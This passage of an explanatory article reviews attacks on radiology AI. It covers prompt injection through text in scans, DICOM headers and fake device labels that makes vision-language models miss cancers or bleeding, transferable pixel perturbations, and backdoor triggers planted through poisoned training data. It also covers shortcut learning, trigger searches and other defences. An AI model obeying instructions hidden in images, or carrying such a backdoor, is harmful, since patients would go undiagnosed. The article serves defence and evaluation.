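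Typing the instruction into the prompt and writing it in the image both worked on most of the models. Putting it in the preceding image worked less well. The team suggests this may be because the model wrote the instruction out in its first answer, where its safeguards could act on it.

Hiding the letters made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Dark letters worked much less well than plain ones against the Claude models, which may have failed to read them. Missed cancers fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no injection, well above the 14%, which suggests that figures from 18 patients are imprecise. On average, injection raised the miss rate by 58 percentage points on CT, 49 on MRI and 32 on ultrasound, but these differences are also uncertain because each figure is based on three patients.

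This kind of attack requires access to the image or the prompt, but not to the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest several ways to get it, including through a disc of scans from an outside clinic or a malicious browser extension that edits what a doctor sends.

### Why the model can't tell a label from an order

Well-built conventional software keeps commands apart from data, so a hospital archive doesn't run a patient's surname as a program. A vision-language model has one place for both. It cuts the image into small squares, and a vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. Another component converts those lists into the format in which the language model receives words. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the chain as

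y = L(M(f(I)), T)

where I is the image, T is the typed prompt, f is the encoder, M is the converter, and L is the language model that produces the answer, y. By the time L starts work, the sentence in the picture and the radiologist's request are entries in one sequence. Nothing reliably marks one entry as an order and another as something to describe.

Developers train models to put the user's request above any text in a document or image. But this is a learned tendency, like the ability to recognise pneumonia, and it can fail on unfamiliar input. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* accordingly defines prompt injection by whether the model interprets the text "as instructions rather than data".

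Filtering out text is difficult in radiology because genuine scans contain text too. Ultrasound machines often write the patient's name, the settings and the measurements into the image. Radiographers place a metal L or R beside the patient to mark the side. These burned-in labels are part of the pixels, so deleting the DICOM header doesn't remove them. A model that ignored all of these labels might report a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

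Harmful text needn't contain a command, so a filter that removes anything resembling a command but lets labels through could miss it. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) wrote phrases such as "biopsy negative for carcinoma" on photographs of skin lesions. Their system included a tool that looks up similar past cases, and the phrase shifted its results towards harmless cases. An overlay of the same size and contrast but with no diagnostic meaning had no measurable effect of this kind, so the tool was responding to what the words meant.

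Attackers can also imitate a medical device's labels. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) disguised a false "no bleeding" message as device information in ten surgical videos that showed bleeding. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, fell from 80% to 50%, as it did with a conspicuous message. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, fell only from 100% to 93%. A filter for such overlays would have to distinguish false device labels from real ones.

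### Pixel changes that carry over to closed models

An attacker can also manipulate an image without adding readable text, using the gradient methods that work on ordinary classifiers. These methods require the model's weights. The weights of GPT and Gemini are secret, so the attacker needs a substitute, usually CLIP, an open vision encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) built an attack that leaves the diseased area untouched. The attacker can alter the image but can't see inside the target model. One program outlines the disease, and another picks the ten largest square patches of background. A language model then writes a false but plausible diagnosis, which the attack prints on a blank picture. Over 300 small steps, the attack adjusts the patches until four versions of CLIP encode parts of the scan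 much as they encode that picture. This in effect writes the false diagnosis into the background in a form meant for the encoder rather than for people. An extra term in the loss draws the model's attention away from the disease.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 public images, including X-rays, CT, MRI, mammograms and ultrasound. It scored 0.67 against InternVL, an open model, and 0.41 against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were released in 2025. The scores combine a language model's grade for the altered diagnosis with a measure of how closely the altered image resembles the original, so they aren't the share of patients misdiagnosed. The researchers write that their score on GPT-5 is nearly double that of the best earlier attack, but their results table lists 0.33 for one earlier attack.

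The changes may also be easier to see than the team suggests. Each background pixel could change by up to 16/255, which is about the same as the contrast of the dark letters in the 2024 experiment. Lowering the limit to 4/255 reduced the language model's grade for the attack on Gemini from 0.48 to 0.33.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues set a stricter condition: the attacker never sends the target model a test image. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, they concentrate the changes on the regions that a caption of the image would mention, because they found that changes to the background carried over poorly between models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ghosh and colleagues avoided the diseased area mainly to hide the tampering, and they steered the model towards a particular false diagnosis.

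In a case study, Zhang, Bai and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays by up to about 8/255 per pixel on average and asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to sort them into four categories: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. It was wrong on 61%. The team doesn't report how often GPT-4.1 was wrong on the unaltered images, so that figure is hard to interpret. A model that guessed would be wrong 75% of the time. The categories also overlap. In the team's main example, the attack changed "lung opacity" to "COVID-19", but COVID-19 often appears on an X-ray as lung opacity.

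Some errors, such as a finding placed on the wrong side, would be harder to spot in a drafted report than a wrong disease. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, found that pixel changes often damaged answers about position more than answers about what the image showed. In one example, Google's medical model MedGemma still identified a catheter in an attacked chest X-ray but changed the reported location of a lung opacity from the left side to the right. Models trained to resist such attacks showed the same imbalance. The attack used the target model's own encoder, so it provides little evidence about closed models.

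### Has the weakness shrunk?

There is some sign that newer models resist written instructions better. When Zhang, Qadir and colleagues kept false text on screen throughout a surgical video, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 22%, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that the text didn't fit the video. Its accuracy under attack is still too low for use in an operating theatre, and both models predate 2026.

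In the closest comparison, a newer model resisted pixel changes no better than an older one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues computed a stronger version of their attack on three CLIP models at once, then tested whether it made other models caption everyday photographs wrongly. It succeeded on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o and 81.7% with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. A language model judged which captions were wrong, and photographs aren't X-rays, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of the risk in a hospital.

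Models released in 2026 also still give way to false medical context. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, showed ten models 240 chest X-rays and asked each to choose one of 12 findings. They then added text that supported either the right answer or a particular wrong one. The results for the three closed models, in percentage of correct answers, were:

| Model | X-ray only | With a true earlier report | With a false earlier report | With a false draft note |
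|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 41.2 | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 35.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 34.2 | 21.7 | 10.4 |

With a false draft note, all three scored only slightly above the 8.3% expected from guessing. Across the ten models, when misleading text turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the false text 74.6% of the time. Misleading pictures, such as an arrow pointing at the wrong spot, also changed many answers, but only 17.6% of those changes matched the false finding. The models interpreted the X-rays poorly even without the extra text, so they had little visual evidence to counter it.

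Other tests suggest that the models rely heavily on text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, were right 83% of the time, whether they received the text and image or only the text. Misleading text cut this to 18% and 17%. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes four systems that kept about half of their correct answers after the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) found in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* that unusual anatomy can mislead such models even without false text.

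The order in which a model receives information can matter as much as the content. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) asked models, including the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to check whether two series of chest CT images covered the same part of the body. When slices were missing, a false line of DICOM data described the pair as complete. Haiku abandoned 2% of the faults it had detected from the image alone when it saw the false line together with the image, but 91% when the line arrived after it had answered.

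Sonnet did better, abandoning none in the first case and 21% in the second. But it abandoned 71% when the false line came back from a software tool, as it would if an AI agent queried the PACS. Asking the models to confirm their decision reversed none of 1,072 correct detections, so pressure alone doesn't explain the changes.

These 2026 tests used false facts rather than hidden commands, so their rates can't be compared directly with those from 2024. They do show that a model that refuses suspicious commands could still accept plausible false facts. An attacker who can edit a header field or an old report wouldn't need to hide an instruction in the image.

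### Defences

The most direct defence is to delete text before it reaches the model. DICOM headers can include detailed clinical notes, according to *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026). A hospital could pass on only a few coded fields, such as the scan type and date. Software could also black out everything outside the body, which would remove a sentence in the margin and part of a background perturbation. This would also remove the marker showing left or right, so the hospital would have to supply that information separately.

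Cropping would not remove text written over the anatomy, and it can make that text easier for the model to read. Models often shrink a large image before analysing it. In the skin experiment by Paul and colleagues, shrinking the whole photograph left the injected letters 2.6 pixels high in a typical case, while cropping to the lesion first left them 9.1 pixels high. The encoders began to respond strongly to the meaning of the words when the letters were between 6 and 10 pixels high.

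Deleting text also deletes useful information. In the test by Lee and colleagues, a true earlier report raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 10.8 points and a false one lowered it by 15, so including earlier reports helps on average unless more than about 42% of them are false. This is a good reason to keep them when errors are accidental, but a weaker one when an attacker chooses which patient's report to falsify.

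A developer can instead tell the model which parts of its input to distrust. Avelar added one sentence warning that the header might be wrong and telling the model to trust the image. With this warning, the share of correct detections that the models abandoned after giving their own answer fell to 9% or less. The protection was uneven, and Haiku still accepted the false line about 95% of the time when it said that a complete pair was missing slices. In the 2024 experiment, a sentence asking for the highest ethical standards reduced successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not significantly help the other three models.

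Such sentences are requests, and the model may not follow them. A firmer separation would restrict the model that sees the image to returning values in a fixed format, such as "nodule: yes" and a size in millimetres. A hidden command could still falsify the finding, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the next program.

Training can also help. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that extra training on misleading examples made an open medical model harder to fool, even on types of image not included in that training, without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Compressing images as JPEGs lowered the average success rate of the pixel-change attack by Zhang, Bai and colleagues from 43% to 29% across eight models, and cleaning the images with a diffusion model lowered it to 26%. Neither method came close to stopping the attack, and those tests used photographs.

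Adding a second model as a checker does not reliably stop these attacks. Clusmann and colleagues told another copy of each model to search the image for malicious content and correct the first answer. This failed for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core, presumably because the checker also followed the instruction hidden in the image.

Paul and colleagues measured this problem by comparing their lookup tool's answers with the vision-language model's. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "not cancer", two wrong answers always agree, so a disagreement can reveal an error only when exactly one answer is wrong. When the lesion was cropped first, both were wrong in 55% of all cases, and the comparison could catch only 29% of the cases with any error. When the whole photograph was shrunk instead, it could catch 57%. The models were small and open, but the logic applies to any yes-or-no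 check. A checker should therefore use different evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans, or be a conventional classifier that can't follow written instructions.

The last defence is to limit what software can do with a false reading. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on invented radiology cases. The agents read records and wrote documents such as follow-up entries. In many cases, one outside document contained a misleading statement but no instruction. With access limits alone, agents made at least one serious error in 19.4% of runs. Adding fixed rules, such as a check that a cited report belongs to the right examination, reduced the rate to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model that reviewed each action before it took effect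 reduced the rate to 13.2%.

Together, these safeguards removed about a third of the serious errors. About two thirds of the actions they blocked were harmless, and the agent had to revise its work. In a preliminary test on scripted attacks, the reviewing model stopped 24 of 25 actions that followed injected instructions, which suggests it recognises an odd instruction more easily than a plausible false fact. All of these cases were text only, so the reviewing model never had to judge a scan.

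### Who is exposed today

Patients who upload scans to a chatbot have little reason to fear an attacker, who would first have to alter the file or the message in transit. Ordinary errors are a much bigger danger. In *HalluCXR* (2026), five of six models invented disease on normal chest X-rays, with near-perfect stated confidence. The six included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. General-purpose chatbots have no FDA authorisation for reading scans, and a patient at home usually has nobody to check the answer against the image.

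As with other manipulated scans, the risk of deliberate injection is higher when the person who supplies the image could gain from the model's answer. One example is a claimant whose insurer uses a vision-language model to screen claims.

Hospitals testing report-drafting tools are exposed mainly through outside material, such as scans on disc and letters from other clinics. A radiologist who reads the image before the draft should notice if the draft omits a tumour, since prompt injection leaves the tumour visible in the image. A radiologist who reads the draft first may miss it, given how often wrong AI advice misled readers in the mammogram experiment. The danger is greater if the tool can also reorder the worklist or close a follow-up request before anyone has looked at the scan.

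Such a hospital can check for the problem during local acceptance testing. Avelar proposes giving the model cases with known answers as the image alone, as the image with false metadata, and with false metadata added after the model has answered. The controls are true metadata after a wrong answer and a neutral request to confirm. A hospital could also include scans with a sentence in the margin, in both plain and barely visible letters. Testing the image alone would not be enough, because Haiku and Sonnet detected nearly all of the CT faults that way but retracted many of those findings when given the false header.

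## Chest X-ray models that learned the wrong signal, by accident or through planted data

The attacks described so far alter a scan, or the text sent with it, after developers have finished the model. A model can also fail because of the images it learned from. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. One example is the style of the metal letter that marks a patient's left side. Shortcuts can arise without an attacker, and there is far more evidence of them in radiology than of backdoors, which someone plants through the training data.

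### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an image

In 2020, many research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. One of their datasets combined 408 positive X-rays, which a public repository had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the images, therefore separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones.

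Their other dataset combined 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. The team trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on unseen images from the training sources, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which one the model was trained on. The team had expected the Spanish data to cause fewer problems because it all came from one region, but models trained on it also did badly on the other dataset.

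DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half the predictive performance. That is about right if measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, since the models lost between 47% and 60% of their margin over chance. The researchers' own department, the Allen School (2021), reported in a news article that accuracy was "reduced by half", a different and more dramatic claim.

The team tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" X-rays might have shown no visible disease. But the drop remained when the team counted only positive X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

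To find out which features the models used, the team first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image corners and the position of the shoulders. The team then trained GANs to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The GANs made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the image borders.

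Finally, the team edited images by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative one from about one in a million to 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it as much. The positive X-ray's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the model was also relying on other features. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative image increased the odds of COVID-19 more than 600-fold. These edits involved very few images, but together with the drop in performance at new hospitals, they make a strong case that the models relied on shortcuts.

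These models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of these models, but possibly only for research.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested datasets, rather than models, for shortcuts. Its "detectives" are networks that respond to only one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell positive from negative images, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. Sharpness and contrast both revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, the dataset behind COVID-Net, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. Even a well-curated collection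 can therefore produce a shortcut if a developer pairs it with negative images from another source.

### Why training favours the marker

In an invented example of how this happens, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. One uses a square side marker, and 900 of its X-rays come from people with the disease. The other uses a round marker, and only 100 of its X-rays do. The developer pools the images and sets aside a random fifth for testing. At a new hospital, radiographers use whichever marker is nearest. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that ignores the lungs and calls every X-ray with a square marker diseased.

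| X-rays | Diseased, square | Diseased, round | Healthy, square | Healthy, round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 720 | 80 | 80 | 720 | 90% |
| Random test set | 180 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| New hospital | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Suppose the lungs also show a genuine sign, present in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model that fits the training data well will combine the two clues. Half of the training patients have the disease, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A square marker multiplies them by 9 (0.9/0.1), and clear lungs divide them by 4 (0.8/0.2). If the clues are otherwise independent, a patient with a square marker and clear lungs gets

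odds = 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%

and the model raises a flag. A patient with visible disease and a round marker gets odds of 4/9, or 31%, and the model misses the disease. With a threshold of 50%, the marker settles every case. The model scores 90% on the random test set and 50% at the new hospital, while a model that used only the lungs would score 80% at both. A developer who had only the random test set would choose the wrong model.

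External validation, testing on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, can reveal the fault because there is no reason to expect the marker to predict disease there. A random split would miss it because the test images come from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the marker predicts disease equally well in both sets. Collecting more images from those hospitals wouldn't help either.

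### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern before the pandemic, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

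A separate network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal side markers helped, but blacking them out would have left plenty of other clues. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model able to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't necessarily use that information for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues tested whether models do use it by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split of cases between the two hospitals.

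| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on internal tests, but they did no better on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but even without them, the internal results are hard to explain unless the models were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

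The original model's fault was also visible without any outside data. Its AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set fell to 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, because identifying the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same one. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the model cleared 71% of the healthy X-rays in the mixed set but only 23% of those from the NIH, the same share as in Indiana. Scoring each hospital separately takes little effort for developers who pool data, but the COVID-19 developers couldn't do it because each of their sources contained only one diagnosis. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

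A model trained at a single hospital can also learn the wrong signal. Zech and colleagues' network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could have used the make of the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

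### Shortcuts that pass external validation

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on images from its training source. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a clue and score just as well at the new one. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, so even an AUC of 0.70 was partly due to shortcuts.

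Chest drains are a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who is already being treated. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a model with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In the NIH test set they used, 63% of the pneumothorax X-rays showed a drain. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so external validation would not expose the shortcut, and the model would do worst on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed, who need it most. To see this, testers have to report results separately for patients without drains.

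Models don't always perform much worse at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in only three of their five main comparisons. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025, includes a certified European product for prostate MRI whose AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 and whose sensitivity fell from 96% to 95%. The review also covers a multiple sclerosis model that scored 0.836 on outside scans, or 0.933 when its developers added synthetic scans to the training data. Six studies are too few to show what is typical, but they suggest that careful developers can now avoid the large drops seen in the COVID-19 models.

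### Foundation models and rare anatomy

Evidence so far suggests that foundation models still learn shortcuts, even though they train on far larger collections, where any one hospital's practices might matter less. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one disease to normal chest X-rays and found that every model tested changed its scores for other diseases. When the generator added a lung mass, Ark+, the foundation model least affected, raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of this may be reasonable, because diseases often occur together, and the generator may have changed more of the image than intended. But adding fluid in the lungs also changed the score for a hernia, and there is no good medical reason for that.

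Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and reports. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older model. They still infer that the model uses drains as a shortcut, because its confidence on X-rays with drains rose in its later layers, where earlier work had found that networks pick up small local objects. This evidence is weak because some of the drain labels came from another model, and three of the five images the team inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one. The data also included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

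Removing every trace of the hospital from a foundation model is a risky remedy. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that scanner and hospital can correlate with how severe or visible a disease is, so removing their traces may also remove useful information.

General vision-language models have a related fault. Their answers describe what bodies usually look like instead of what the image shows. Mayer and colleagues tested 25 models and three medical students on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side of the chest the tip of the heart is on.

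| Reader | Correct, ordinary anatomy | Correct, unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |

When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models counted two in 96% of cases. In one family of models, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on ordinary anatomy from 71% to 78%, but on unusual anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models about rare anatomy usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, and giving them more time to reason changed little. All the models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The study also used single images from public sources, and counting kidneys is a different task from diagnosing disease.

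Ordinary external validation would hardly reveal this fault. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom. If no other variant occurred, a model that always answered "two kidneys" would be right 99.8% of the time and still miss every one of these patients. To detect the fault, testers have to collect the rare cases deliberately.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

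Someone who can add images to a training set can create a shortcut deliberately. The attacker pastes a small mark, the trigger, onto some images and gives them a false label. Because the mark appears on no other training images, it predicts the false label perfectly, and training gives it a large weight for the same reason as the square marker. The trained model reads unmarked X-rays normally. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the mark to a patient's X-ray. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this requires no calculation at that point and no access to the model's weights.

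Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, planted a backdoor in COVID-Net, a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They added a nearly white square of 5 by 5 pixels near the lower right corner of 698 training images, about 10% of the total, changed the labels on those images, and trained the model further. The model then gave the label they wanted on 85% to 100% of test images with the square, depending on the label. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly.

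Hospitals and companies often download a public model and continue training it on their own images. Matsuo and Takemoto imitated this by retraining the model on 6,980 clean X-rays. The square still produced the attacker's chosen label on 60% to 80% of test images. That range overstates the attack's effect, because a third of the test images already belonged to the chosen class. If the model classified all of those correctly, the backdoor changed the answer on about 40% to 70% of the others. When the backdoor was designed to cause any wrong answer instead of a particular one, retraining removed most of the effect, leaving a success rate of about 10%.

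Other experiments used even less conspicuous triggers. *Explainability Matters* planted a backdoor with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a chest X-ray model. The model followed the false labels with an AUC of up to 1.00 when the trigger was present and still reached 0.85 on clean images. *BadToken* (2025) used an ordinary "L" side marker as the trigger for a vision-language model, which then added a harmful suggestion to its answer on 98% of 50 test X-rays. Such a common mark would set off the backdoor without the attacker's help, but it would also make the backdoor easier to find because some of the hospital's own test images would carry it.

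An attacker might be able to add a trigger without access to the hospital's computers. On an X-ray about 40 cm and 480 pixels wide, 5 pixels cover roughly 4 mm, so a small piece of metal on the skin might work as the trigger. But it would have to appear in nearly the right place, and none of these experiments tried it on a person.

### How many poisoned images an attacker needs

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a model, however large its training set. For image classifiers, they report attack success rates of 70% to 95%. They explain that training repeats each image, so 250 poisoned images expose the model to the trigger 750 to 1,250 times over three to five rounds. Adding clean images does little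 to counteract this, presumably because none of them contains the trigger, so none contradicts the false rule.

If this is right, a radiographer or research assistant who contributes images to a shared dataset could plant a backdoor over a few weeks. 250 images would be 0.025% of a dataset of a million. Limiting each hospital to 1% of the data would still allow each one to contribute 10,000.

The evidence for radiology is much thinner than the review's summary suggests. Most of the image experiments behind that summary used standard collections of everyday photographs, and only some used medical images. The review's main radiology case, in which 250 planted images make a model miss lung cancers, is hypothetical, as are its estimates that detection would take months or years. The review cites no documented attack on a hospital. Matsuo and Takemoto's 698 images made up a tenth of their training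 set, so their result can't show whether the same number would work in a training set of a million images.

The risk may be greater when developers adapt a foundation model, because adaptation can take very few images. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in a setting with 32 training images per class, of which 5% are poisoned, or about three images in total for a two-class task.

### Why validation misses a backdoor

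External validation can expose an accidental shortcut because lettering, machines and patients differ between hospitals. A backdoor's trigger, however, doesn't appear in any hospital's X-rays until the attacker uses it. A backdoored model can therefore pass an internal test, an external test and a hospital's acceptance test with normal scores, even if each includes 100,000 X-rays. Internal test images drawn from a clean source won't contain the trigger, even though some training images do. If the developer randomly splits one poisoned collection into training and test sets, some test images will contain the trigger, but they will also have false labels, so the model's wrong answers will count as correct.

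Testers can't try every possible trigger. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a 5-by-5 square would have about 33.5 million patterns and could sit in 226,576 positions on a 480-by-480 image, which makes 7.6 trillion combinations for each X-ray. A model will often respond to near copies of its trigger, which reduces the number testers need to try, but they still don't know the trigger's size or shape.

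Saliency maps have the same limitation. *Explainability Matters* found that when an image contains the trigger, the map may highlight the corner and reveal the backdoor. On clean images, the map shows no sign of it. Matsuo and Takemoto add that an attacker can train a model to produce innocent-looking maps, and that this kind of defence had failed against triggers that slightly warp the whole image.

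### Data provenance and trigger searches

Data provenance is a record of where each training image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Such a record would have exposed the weakness of the COVID-19 collections at once, since nobody could say how the images copied from papers and websites had been cropped or processed. Automated checks can also help find weaknesses in a collection. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool, AutoQC, that summarises a large collection and picks out images for a person to review before training begins.

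Provenance is a weaker defence against a deliberate attack. Cryptography can show that nobody changed a dataset in transit, but *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that even a trusted source may supply data that someone has already corrupted. A scanner's digital signature would expose a square pasted on later, but not a false label. Comparing each label with the original radiology report would catch the kind of mislabelling that Matsuo and Takemoto used, but not a "clean-label" attack, in which each poisoned image fits its label. *CBV* (2026) describes an attacker who knows nothing about developers' models but publishes natural-looking poisoned data of this kind in a public repository and waits for them to download it. Once someone discovered the problem, a developer could at least use the provenance record to identify which images to remove.

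A developer can also search the training data for signs of poisoning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two established methods. Both use the network's internal activity for each training image, a list of numbers h. Activation clustering sorts the images that share a label into groups with similar activity. Images that the model calls "normal" because of a white square tend to form a small group of their own, apart from those it calls normal because the lungs are clear. The spectral method gives each image i a score

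sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

where μ is the average activity for that label and v is the direction in which the activity varies most. Poisoned images tend to have high scores, so the developer removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains the model. Unusual but genuine patients can also score highly, and discarding them would make the model worse at rare anatomy. The paper notes that few publicly available tools of this kind exist for healthcare security teams.

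If the training data are unavailable, someone with the model's weights can look for the trigger itself. The search looks for a mask m and a pattern p that turn every clean image x into a chosen class k, while keeping the mask as small as possible:

minimise Σ L(f(x(1 − m) + p·m), k) + λ|m|

Here f is the model, L is the loss for class k, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The search follows the gradient, so it doesn't need to try trillions of patterns. If one class needs only a tiny patch and the others need large ones, the tester has probably found a backdoor. The comparison is less informative for a chest X-ray model with only two or three classes, and the search can miss a trigger that spreads faintly across the whole image. The search could also find accidental shortcuts, such as the side marker that raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from one in a million to 50%, which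 a developer would also want to know about.

Hospitals that buy a commercial product usually have neither its training data nor its weights, so they depend on the supplier to run these searches. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the product with models from other suppliers, or with its own earlier versions, and having radiologists review the scans on which they disagree. Nobody has yet tested this in a hospital. The comparison would fail if the models had learned from the same poisoned public dataset, because they could all make the same mistake.

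## What clinical trials of radiology AI establish

Most of the tests described so far used stored images, whereas a clinical trial uses the software in a working hospital and follows the patients. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to get the AI or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference between them is probably due to the software. Two such trials in radiology each covered more than 90,000 examinations. In the Swedish trial, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers with far fewer readings. In the English trial, AI led to faster chest X-ray reports but not to faster diagnosis of lung cancer.

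### MASAI: one radiologist or two

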